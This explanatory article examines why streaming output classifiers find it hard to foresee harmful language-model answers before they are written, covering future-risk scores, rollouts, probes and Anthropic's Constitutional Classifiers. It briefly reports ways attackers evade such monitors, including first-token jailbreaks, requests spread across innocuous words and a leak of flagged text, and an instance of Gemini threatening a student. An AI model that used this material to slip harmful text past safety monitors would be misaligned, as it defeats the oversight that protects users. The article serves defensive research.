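# Why Classifiers Struggle to Predict Harmful Language-Model Output Before It Is Written, and What This Means for Streamed Answers

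## How an answer is written, streamed and checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and most of them show an answer while the model is still writing it. The companies behind them also screen answers for harm, since a model can produce dangerous or abusive text despite training meant to prevent it. They do much of this screening with a second model, an output classifier, which scores the text written by the first model, the generator. Unlike a forum moderator, who judges a finished post, an output classifier that works on a live answer has only the prefix, the part written so far.

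### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but text in other languages is split into more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

At each step, the generator uses the user's prompt and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for every token that could come next. For the phrase "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The generator then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and repeats the computation on the longer phrase, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This continues until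 it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Models that write this way, from left to right and based on their own earlier output, are called autoregressive, and they are the most common kind in use.

In that example, the phrase continues with "all the" in about a third of runs (0.44 × 0.77). No finished draft exists at any point, so nobody, including the company that runs the model, can look up token 201 before the program draws it. If the program always takes the likeliest token instead of drawing at random, the answer becomes repeatable, but the only way to learn how it ends is still to run every step. Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, may well include a draft in that working, but they also write it token by token and then generate the answer afresh. Whether the generator's internal numbers already contain hints about the ending is a separate, empirical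 question.

### Why products stream

Streaming means sending an answer to the user piece by piece while the generator is still producing it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses*, the company's programming interface generates the entire output before sending it unless the developer requests streaming. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), by contrast, describes streaming as the default for nearly every chatbot answer.

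Developers stream answers so that users wait less. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, another developer guide, ranks streaming as the most effective way to do this, because it cuts the wait to "a second or less". This wait is the time to first token, which Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, define as the interval between submitting a prompt and seeing the first token on the screen. Streaming does not change the time to the complete answer.

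If the first token of a 500-token answer arrives after one second and the others follow at 25 tokens a second, the rate that Tan and colleagues fixed in their experiment, the last token arrives after about 21 seconds (1 + 499/25). With streaming, the user starts reading after one second. Without it, the user waits about 21 seconds and then gets the whole answer at once. According to older research on computer response times, which Tan and colleagues review, a user's train of thought breaks after a wait of about one second and attention drifts after about ten. Streaming keeps the wait before reading at about the one-second limit, while the wait without it is about twice the ten-second limit.

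The gap is much smaller for short answers from fast models. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, timed a chat window built for psychology experiments. The first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without, depending on the model. The replies were short, typically 800 characters at most, judging by how fast the window displayed them. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models, Chen and colleagues found a median of 4.3 seconds to a complete answer for a set of repeated prompts, many as simple as asking for the capital of France. A quarter of the answers still took more than 20 seconds.

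Users react modestly to the wait. In the compar:IA data, each doubling of the duration of the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%, and most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. However, in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, 240 participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token, and those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful, while logged behavior did not change. Those participants had tasks to complete and could not simply leave, so the compar:IA field data are the better guide to whether people stay.

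Seeing an answer unfold also seems to affect how people judge it, apart from how long they wait. For some repeated prompts, compar:IA showed a stored answer almost instantly instead of streaming a new one. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen in both forms. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. An answer held back for a safety check is a somewhat different case, since the stored text came early rather than late and often stood beside an answer still in progress. Still, the result suggests that if a product gives up streaming, users may like its answers less as well as wait longer for them.

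### Four moments for a check

*SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), sorts checks into three stages: before the prompt reaches the model, during the model's computation and after it. For streamed answers, it helps to split the middle stage in two, making four stages in all, because a model that has read the prompt but written nothing is in a very different position from one that is halfway through an answer.

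*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a prompt check has a complete text to work with, unlike a check on streamed output. The prompt check need not delay the answer, because developers can start it and the generation together and cancel the generation if the prompt fails, as OpenAI advises. But the prompt check doesn't cover the answer, and the same request can lead the generator to produce either a harmful reply or a polite refusal.

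Just before writing the first token, the generator turns the prompt into a hidden state, the vector of numbers from which it derives that token. A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors, so it can use the way the generator has processed the request, while a prompt check can use only the wording. But no answer has been written yet, and many could follow from the same state. Probes also need access to the generator's internals and, as Kavumba and colleagues point out, do not transfer easily from one model to another.

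While the model is writing an answer, a check can use the prompt, the prefix and, if the operator allows it, the hidden states, but not the continuation, which has not been written yet. With each token, the check has more evidence, and the user has read more of the answer.

A check can cover the whole answer, including a late turn that changes the meaning of what came before, only after the last token. Many moderation tools work at this point. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with an answer, the scores come only once the full output is available. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted conversations, adopts the three stages of *SoK* and describes the last one as inspecting the response "before returning it to the user". That isn't possible with a streamed answer, because the user has already received it by the time it is complete.

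### Refusals and stops

Two different events can keep a user from getting a harmful answer. One is a refusal by the generator. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lists methods for doing so, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The generator writes a refusal such as "I can't help with that" token by token, and the product displays it in the same way as any other text.

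The other is a stop, in which a classifier ends the answer from outside, regardless of which token the generator would have drawn next. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on Claude, shows how the two look to the software receiving the answer. A refusal by the model comes back as a standard text response. When a streaming classifier steps in, the response carries a special stop reason, the policy category (cyber, for instance) and a short explanation. It may also contain a fragment of text, and the page's example breaks off after "Hello..". The page separately lists cases in which the request fails a validation check and the developer gets an error code. A classifier stop does not count as an error, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it. Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both the model's text and the classifier's intervention, which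 is one reason to call the latter a stop.

When a model refuses a harmful request, its answer is harmless, so flagging that answer counts as an error in the classifier's score.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,082 prompts with answers and sorted them by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer was. Their counts can help define the usual measures, using the example of a hypothetical crude check that recognises harmful prompts perfectly and flags every answer to one without reading it.

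| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (harmful prompt) | 12,677 | 6,091 | 18,768 |
| Not flagged (harmless prompt) | 160 | 10,154 | 10,314 |
| Total | 12,837 | 16,245 | 29,082 |

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the check flags, here 12,677 of 12,837, or 98.8%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, here 12,677 of 18,768, or 67.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the check flags, here 6,091 of 16,245, or 37.5%. Some papers call this the false positive rate, and some report the share of harmful answers missed, which is 100% minus recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, a set of university course slides by Hockenmaier, gives the formula as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The crude check's F1 is 80.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

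That score makes the rule look better than it is, because the rule would block more than a third of all harmless answers. F1 ignores the 10,154 harmless answers that the check correctly leaves alone, so it has to be read alongside the false alarm rate.

A classifier's measured performance also depends on where the answers come from. Li and colleagues added harmful answers from a model that lacked the usual safeguards, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer harmful answers than their collection. Precision suffers most when a classifier moves to ordinary traffic. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier flags 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000, so its precision is below 9%.

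### A late check or a partial one

None of these measures accounts for when the classifier flags an answer. A classifier that catches a harmful answer at its last token scores as well as one that catches it at the tenth token. This difference matters greatly for a streamed answer, because the user sees the text as it is written.

If a harmful passage starts at token 200 of the earlier 500-token answer, it reaches the screen after about nine seconds. A check on the full text cannot start before second 21. If the check takes half a second, the start of the passage has been on screen for more than 12 seconds by the time it finishes. The operator can avoid this by withholding the answer until the check is over, but then the first word arrives after 21.5 seconds instead of one. Kavumba and colleagues call this choice undesirable, and Li and colleagues describe the same two outcomes, leaked text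 or added delay.

A check on the full answer has all the evidence, but it comes after the user has read the text unless the user waits for it. Checking the prefix as it grows can catch harmful text in time, but is less accurate because part of the evidence is missing. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate" and that streaming therefore makes moderation harder. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to training. Several tools apply a classifier trained on complete texts to fragments, and it tends to flag harmful text late because it judges better the more of the answer it has. In scores that Kavumba and colleagues collected over six test sets, a version of the Qwen3Guard classifier that reads finished answers averages an F1 of 83.6, and a streaming version of the same size averages 80.4. The two versions also differ in their training, so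 the gap of about three points is only a rough measure of how much the missing text reduces accuracy.

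## Why the beginning of an answer does not settle its end

Some answers change direction partway through. Li and colleagues quote one that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities. It then continues, "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and gives a step-by-step guide. Everything before "However" would pass as a responsible answer. To catch such an answer early, a classifier has to score how the text is likely to continue as well as what it already contains.

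### The future-risk score

Kavumba and colleagues define a score of this kind. Take a prompt and a prefix, and consider every way in which the answer could continue to its end. A judge, in practice another classifier, gives each completed answer a verdict between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The future-risk score, V, is the average of these verdicts, with likelier continuations counting for more:

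V(prompt, prefix) = Σ P(continuation | prompt, prefix) × verdict(prompt, prefix + continuation)

The sum runs over all possible continuations. If the judge gives only zeros and ones, V is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. For example, a V of 0.05 means that one in 20 answers with this beginning will be harmful.

V can be high before any harmful text exists. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words contain no usable instruction, so a check for harm in the text so far lets them through, but V is high if the likely continuations are instructions. V can also stay low early in an answer that later becomes harmful. Words such as "I", "The" and "This" can begin both harmful and harmless answers, so after one of them V should stay close to its value before the first token.

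The definition does not specify who judges the answers or where the continuations come from. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into V. Kavumba and colleagues draw their continuations from four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, so that the score depends less on any one model. That suits a classifier meant to work with many generators. But measuring how early anyone could foresee the end of one particular answer requires continuations from the generator that is writing it.

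### Why even a perfect score can come late

With the generator's own continuations, V has a simple property: its present value equals the average of its possible values one token later. The reason is that every continuation starts with some next token. Sort the continuations by that token, and the average verdict within each group is the value V will have if the generator picks that token. Weighting the groups by the probabilities of their tokens then gives back the present V:

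V(prompt, prefix) = Σ P(token | prompt, prefix) × V(prompt, prefix + token)

At the end of the answer, no continuations remain to average over, so V equals the verdict. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the same identity in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* to train a scorer that steers a generator towards better answers. If the continuations come from a mix of other models, as in the work of Kavumba and colleagues, the identity holds only approximately for the generator in use.

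A correct score therefore never drifts in a predictable direction. If an operator could tell in advance that V was about to rise, the current value would be too low. Large rises from a low value must also be rare. If V starts at 0.05, it can reach 0.5 in at most one answer in ten, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.05.

Now put invented numbers on the poaching answer. Just before "However", V is 0.05. With probability 0.04 the next token is "However", and V jumps to 0.65. Otherwise V falls to 0.025. The average is 0.04 × 0.65 + 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.05, as it must be. Among 1,000 answers that share this prefix, the counts are as follows:

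| Next token | Answers | Harmful in the end | Harmless in the end | V after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "However" | 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.65 |
| Anything else | 960 | 24 | 936 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0.05 |

Suppose a forecaster computes V exactly. Just before "However", its forecast is 0.05. An operator who stopped the answer there would have to stop all 1,000, including 950 harmless ones. One token later, the operator can stop only the 40 answers with "However", of which 26 are harmful and 14 are harmless. Better training could not produce this warning any earlier, because the generator had not yet drawn the token that separates these 40 answers from the rest. The other 24 harmful answers have not yet turned toward harm and will need later warnings.

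The table also shows why "However" moves the score so far. It comes next in 26 of the 50 answers that end up harmful (52%) and in 14 of the 950 that don't (1.5%), so it is about 35 times as common in the harmful group. A word that is equally common in both groups leaves V unchanged. "However" may well be such a word in other contexts, since many harmless answers contain it.

### How often an answer turns on one token

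*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a general account of sudden turns in generated text. It treats the texts that a generator can write as a mixture of groups, such as safe and unsafe answers, and examines what happens when a text is cut short and the generator writes the rest again. Suppose a generator that writes about both cats and dogs has written a story about a cat. If the cut removes only the last few words, the new version is still about a cat, but if it removes the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog. The paper proves that the change from one case to the other can fall within a narrow stretch of text, called a "critical window", and its theorem makes no assumption about what the texts look like.

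The theorem does not establish how often harmful answers have such a window late in the text. The paper's experiments used three small open models on seven sets of maths and reasoning problems, where the windows often coincided with mistakes. Its evidence on harm comes from reported cases. In one, Google's Gemini abruptly threatened a student who was using it to study. In others, attackers bypassed the safety training of Llama models by manipulating the first few tokens of the answer, so the window can also come at the start.

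Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured token by token where an answer changes course. They took an answer by GPT-3.5 and, at each position, listed the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They had the model complete the answer 30 times from each alternative and recorded the final answers. In a question about an American actress, the right name, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia" instead, and from then on nearly all completions ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the result depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis, which a list of suspicious words would probably not include.

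Most answers in that study had no sharp turn. The share with at least one was 63% in a letter puzzle, 27% to 43% in four sets of maths and knowledge questions, 7% in short stories and zero in a coin-flip task, with 30 examples per task. In answers with no detected turn, the model usually favoured a single outcome throughout, so an early forecast can be very good.

However, those figures describe only the path that the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that it would complete an answer without drawing an alternative token that sharply changes the outcome. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Small risks add up over a long text. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being such a fork, the chance of at least one in 500 tokens is about 63% (1 − 0.998^500). V at the start of an answer takes these later forks into account, but it does not show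 which of them the answer will take.

These percentages do not carry over to harm, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and none of the tasks involved anything dangerous. The same method can measure V if a harm verdict replaces the final answer.

### Chance, missing information and meaning

The end of an answer is hard to predict partly because of chance. In the poaching example, the generator's weights and hidden states determine only the probability that "However" comes next, which is 0.04, and not whether it does. This limits every classifier equally, regardless of its size or its access to the generator.

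A classifier that reads only text also lacks information about the generator. Suppose two generators often write the same opening sentence, after which one produces a harmful answer in 1% of cases and the other in 40%. If both are equally common and the classifier cannot tell which one is writing, its best estimate is 20.5%, which is far too high for the first and far too low for the second. Training on answers from the actual generator reduces this error.

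A probe that reads the generator's hidden states can also reduce it. But the generator computes those states from the prompt, the prefix and its fixed weights, so they contain no information about later random draws. A perfect probe would output 0.05 before "However", just like the perfect forecaster. Experiments are needed to show how close real probes come to that.

When a model has hidden reasoning, a classifier that receives only the visible answer lacks even more of the relevant information. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say to some degree, while a language model may determine it word by word unless it has a hidden chain of thought. If that chain of thought already contains a decision to refuse, the end of the answer is much less uncertain than it appears from the visible prefix. An operator can remove part of this uncertainty by giving the classifier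 the chain of thought.

The remaining difficulty is that harm often depends on the meaning of a whole text. A profanity filter avoids this problem because it can judge each word as it arrives. Suppose an answer starts "Dear customer, we have locked your account. Please click the link below". The next sentence may explain that this is a typical phishing message and point out the warning signs, or it may complete the message so that the user can send it to strangers. The generator may also stop and decline to write any more. Only the later text determines whether the same opening is a quotation, a tool for fraud or the start of a refusal.

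This leads classifiers to stop harmless answers and miss harmful ones. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming classifier that may stop an answer at the last word of "how to overdose", although the passage is about preventing overdoses. The paper also describes attacks that spread a harmful request over innocuous words, so that no single token reveals it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that answers about weapons, malware, self-harm, drugs or extremism are often legitimate, so topic is also a poor guide to harm.

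Sometimes the prefix does settle whether an answer is harmful. Once the answer contains a complete recipe for a poison, a closing warning not to use it changes nothing, and V is 1 or close to it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which deals with searching among partial solutions, distinguishes sound checks from learned scores. A sound check rejects a partial text only if no acceptable ending exists, a guarantee that learned scores generally lack. A sound check for harm would never stop a harmless answer, but in most cases it could act only after the harmful text had appeared. An operator who wants to stop answers earlier has to accept stopping some that would have ended well.

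### Looking one token ahead

An operator could give the classifier the generator's next-token probabilities, including the 4% chance of "However", before the next word appears. This would not improve a perfect forecaster's prediction, because V already averages over those probabilities. The operator still could not tell which 40 of 1,000 answers with the same prefix will continue with "However".

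An ordinary classifier could gain a little from seeing the probabilities the generator assigns to possible continuations, because they show some of the generator's habits, which a text-only classifier has to infer. A generator that gives a refusal phrase a probability of 90% is more likely to refuse than one that gives it 5%, even if both have written the same words so far. But outsiders often can't get these probabilities. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API does not provide them, so the paper estimates indirectly how likely each branch was.

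Even with full access, the operator can see only one token ahead, and a harmful passage often begins with an ordinary word such as "However" or "Here". To compute V from next-token probabilities, the operator would have to follow each plausible token, and each plausible token after it, to the end of the answer. With just two plausible tokens at each step, there are more than a million paths (2^20) after 20 steps.

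If the operator delays the display by a few words, the classifier can score "However" and what follows before the user sees them. The delay does not make the forecast any earlier, and the user has to wait longer for the text.

### What if the generator always picks the likeliest token?

An operator might try to remove chance by having the generator always choose the most likely token. The prompt then determines the whole answer, so V is 0 or 1 from the start, assuming the judge gives only those two verdicts. In the example, a token with a probability of 0.04 would never be the most likely, so the poaching answer would not change direction at that point.

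But the operator still has to run every step to learn the ending, which takes as long as waiting for the finished answer. A classifier can guess the ending sooner, but its task is much the same as before. Its uncertainty now comes from steps the model hasn't run yet rather than from random sampling.

Fixed endings do help when the same prompt comes back, because the operator can check the answer once and reuse the verdict. This works for a common question at the start of a chat, but longer conversations rarely repeat word for word. A small change in wording may also lead to a different answer. In a physics question studied by Bigelow and colleagues, the digit that settled the result had a probability of 54%, and the main alternative had 29%. When two tokens are closer than that, a slight rephrasing could plausibly change which one is more likely.

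### Sampling endings while the answer is still in progress

An operator who cannot calculate V could estimate it with rollouts. The generator finishes the prefix several times, a judge reads each result, and the operator averages the verdicts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes this as an option when learned estimates are unreliable. Kavumba and colleagues use 16 rollouts per prefix, but they run them in advance to produce training targets for their classifier.

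Doing the same live would take an enormous amount of computation. In a 500-token answer, a rollout has about 250 tokens left to write on average, so 16 rollouts at each position would add 16 × 500 × 250, or about 2 million tokens, which is 4,000 times the length of the answer. The judge would also have to read nearly 8,000 complete texts. Bigelow and colleagues spent about 1 million tokens on each answer they analysed, roughly $2 at GPT-3.5 prices, so they used only 30 examples per task. *GenARM* (2024), a paper on steering generators, also says that writing out full continuations at every token substantially increases the computation needed.

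Paying to run the 16 rollouts in parallel would not solve the timing problem, because it doesn't shorten any of them. A rollout from token 200 has 300 tokens to write. At the generator's speed, 25 tokens a second in the earlier example, that takes 12 seconds, so the rollout finishes when the real answer does. A faster model would help. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, so its 300 tokens would take about three seconds, but in that time the user would receive more than 70 further tokens. If the generator is a different model, the rollouts also show how the faster model would have finished the answer, which may be a poor guide to how the generator will finish it.

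Sixteen rollouts also give only a rough estimate of V. When the true V is 0.05, the typical error is about 0.05, as large as V itself, and in 44% of cases all 16 endings are harmless. Large overestimates are rarer, but a long answer gives them many chances to occur. If V stayed at 0.05 throughout, the estimate would still reach 0.25 or more at three or four of the 500 positions by chance. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Bigelow and colleagues, addresses the problem of telling real turns from sampling noise. The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

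*Forking Fast* examines two ways to reduce computation: taking fewer samples at each position, or sampling only at every few tokens or sentences. Taking 16 samples at every twentieth token reduces the number of tokens generated for the 500-token answer from 2 million to 96,000. That is still 192 times the length of the answer, and a change just after one checkpoint goes undetected until the next. Researchers who study a finished answer can look at the points on both sides of a jump to decide whether it is real, but a live check has only the points before the jump and the first one after it.

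An operator could also shorten the rollouts. Looking 20 tokens ahead at every position takes 160,000 tokens instead of 2 million and would often be enough to see what follows "However". But most of these samples are unfinished, so the judge again has to assess partial text. *GenARM* reports that scorers built for whole answers become inaccurate on incomplete ones.

Wang and colleagues try a way of looking ahead that uses less computation. When their streaming classifier flags a token, a second check generates a short prediction of the rest of the answer, then reasons over the prefix and the prediction together to make its own safety classification. The system stops the answer only if both the classifier and the second check find it unsafe. The generator keeps writing during the check, so there is little added delay, but more text can reach the user before a stop.

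With GPT-4o as the generator, the full system wrongly blocked an average of 7.2% of answers across four tests of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.7% without the second check. Much of that drop may come from requiring two verdicts instead of one, since the comparison removes the prediction and the second verdict together. The check did not reduce missed harm. Attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases with it and 12.0% without it, as one would expect, because the system looks ahead only after the streaming classifier flags the prefix.

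## Separate classifier models and what they cost

A trained classifier can score a prefix in one pass, without sampling any endings. Many developers pay for one even though the generator is also trained to refuse.

### Why developers add a second model

Developers use separate classifiers partly because a generator's refusals are hard to repair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that when a model was trained to resist attacks that had worked before, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. A developer can retrain or replace a separate classifier without changing the generator. The classifier can also follow a written policy. The developer lists what is allowed and what is not, generates training examples from the list, and repeats the process when the list changes.

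A second model also helps because it makes different mistakes. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts from people they had invited to break their safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. These rates are low because many participants had altered the questions to get past the safeguards. Adding a classifier for prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding another for answers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers began as copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so training for a different task was apparently enough to make them catch what the generator missed.

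With a separate classifier, the operator pays for a second model to process text that the generator has already processed, and accepts either some delay or some harmful text reaching the user before it is flagged. Most of these classifiers also receive only the text, not the generator's hidden states.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the generator has written 40 tokens in reply to a question about cleaning products. The operator's software passes the prompt and those 40 tokens to the classifier, which may split the text into tokens differently. The classifier computes a vector, called a hidden state, for the newest token. A final layer multiplies the vector's entries by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The software compares the score with a threshold, say 0.5. If the score is 0.03, the answer continues and the check runs again after the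 next token. If the score is 0.7, the software ends the answer.

That last step can fail even when the classifier is right. During Anthropic's tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. At 25 tokens a second, that is about five seconds of text. One participant's report looked like a complete defeat of the safeguards until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

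### Rereading the answer or storing earlier work

A classifier that runs after every token of an answer can either reprocess the whole text each time or reuse its earlier computation. With a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a classifier that reprocesses everything handles 101 tokens at the first check, 102 at the second and 600 at the last, for a total of 175,250 (500 × 100 for the prompt, plus 500 × 501/2 for the answer). A classifier that reuses its earlier computation processes each token once, or 600 in all.

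Long conversations make the gap far larger. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600. With an input of that length, a classifier that checked a 500-token answer from scratch at every token would read about 9.8 million tokens, compared with fewer than 20,000 if it reused stored computation.

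Storing hidden states works if the classifier reads from left to right, as the generator does. The states of earlier tokens then don't depend on later ones, so they stay valid as the answer grows. Many older moderation tools use models that read in both directions, where a new word changes the representation of every word before it, so they have to reprocess the whole text each time. Storage also takes up memory for every open conversation, and the classifier still has to relate each new token to all the stored ones.

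An operator who must use a rereading classifier can run it less often. Checking every 50 tokens reduces the total for the short prompt to 3,750 tokens, but harmful text can stream for up to two seconds before the next check begins.

### Classifiers for finished texts

Many well-known open classifiers take complete texts as input. Kavumba and colleagues describe Llama Guard (2023) and WildGuard (2024) as models that classify a finished prompt or answer by a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) can adapt to different policies, but it also needs the full text. An operator can run such a model on a growing answer, but Li and colleagues point out that tools that do this encode the same text again at each step.

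Li and colleagues also count Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the systems that lack native support for streaming. But Sharma and colleagues describe an output classifier that gives a score at every token. The confusion may come from Sharma and colleagues' main automated tests, which mostly used complete answers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules defining restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted list is very important for limiting false alarms.

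The team then turned the rules into training data using a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote requests for each category, with both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any remaining refusals. The team created more examples by translating and rephrasing these, then added simulated attacks and harmless text that contractors had collected.

The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the prompt, and the other reads only the answer and estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer classifier reuses its computation from earlier tokens. When a score passes the threshold, the system ends the answer immediately. Training a classifier on unfinished text raises problems because the labels describe finished answers.

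The first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and an estimated 183 took an active part. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions.

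Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version by fine-tuning the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limiting the rules to chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model blocked more than 95% of attacks with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the rules covered all four kinds of weapon, the same improved methods had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so a broader policy can block many more harmless answers.

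To find out how much a user would see before the stop, the team took 10,000 answers produced by attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer blocked by the output classifier at the token where the score first passed the threshold, then used a language model to judge whether the text before the cut was already harmful. The model rated it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attacks. This share is small, but it depends on the model's judgement of how much detail is dangerous.

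### What the extra computation figure includes

Sharma and colleagues estimated the extra computation at 23.7%, based on Anthropic's prices per token and the average lengths from the 1,000 exchanges. For simplicity, they assumed that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is finished.

Nearly all of that cost comes from checking the prompts. Both classifiers are the same size, and the input classifier reads about 19,300 of the roughly 19,900 tokens in an average exchange, or 97%. On these assumptions, checking the answer adds less than 1% to the cost of running the generator.

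Anthropic's later work suggests that this is too low for live checking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) moved the checking of answers from a small model to a Haiku-sized one, and the total cost of the classifiers rose by about half. If answers accounted for only 3% of the cost, the change could not have raised the total that much. A likely explanation is that hardware processes a long text more efficiently in one go than token by token. The 23.7% is therefore better read as an estimate for checking finished answers than as a measured cost of streaming.

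Developers may choose to use more computation because larger classifiers work better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate. But fine-tuning saves computation. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier took more computation than using the fine-tuned Haiku models, and led to more refusals of ordinary traffic.

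### Judging the answer together with its prompt

A classifier that reads only the answer lacks the context the prompt provides. "Add the second ingredient slowly and keep stirring" is harmless in a reply about custard, but may not be in a reply about explosives. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then the answer in light of the prompt. It scores new tokens in batches while the generator is writing, and reuses stored computation so that it doesn't have to reread the prompt each time. The existing input classifier could do this without special training.

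To compare the systems, the team again paid people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger across all three newer systems, which read the prompt and answer together. Participants found eight such attacks in 993,000 queries to these systems, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. But the newer systems also used newer models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests, so reading the prompt may not explain the whole improvement.

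### A cheap check first

The exchange classifier uses about 50% more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to run it less often. In their two-stage system, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier has to be oversensitive, because a harmful answer that it misses never reaches the stronger one. This is acceptable because a false alarm by the small classifier uses some extra computation but does not interrupt the user.

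The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the strong one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the strong classifier costs one unit per exchange, 100 exchanges cost 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, or 43 instead of 100. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, the figure Cunningham and colleagues also give. Once few exchanges reach the second stage, most of the remaining savings have to come from making the first stage cheaper.

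Cunningham and colleagues' final system therefore starts with a probe on the generator's hidden states, which adds almost no computation because the generator produces those states anyway. For one open model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small external classifier takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Combining them helps because the mistakes of a probe and an external classifier overlap less than those of two external classifiers.

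The following figures from Cunningham and colleagues set the cost of the older design at 100.

| System | Computation | Refused production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage design accounts for only part of the saving. Newer models and better software separately reduced the strong classifier's compute to about a third of what it was. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a generator that uses less compute.

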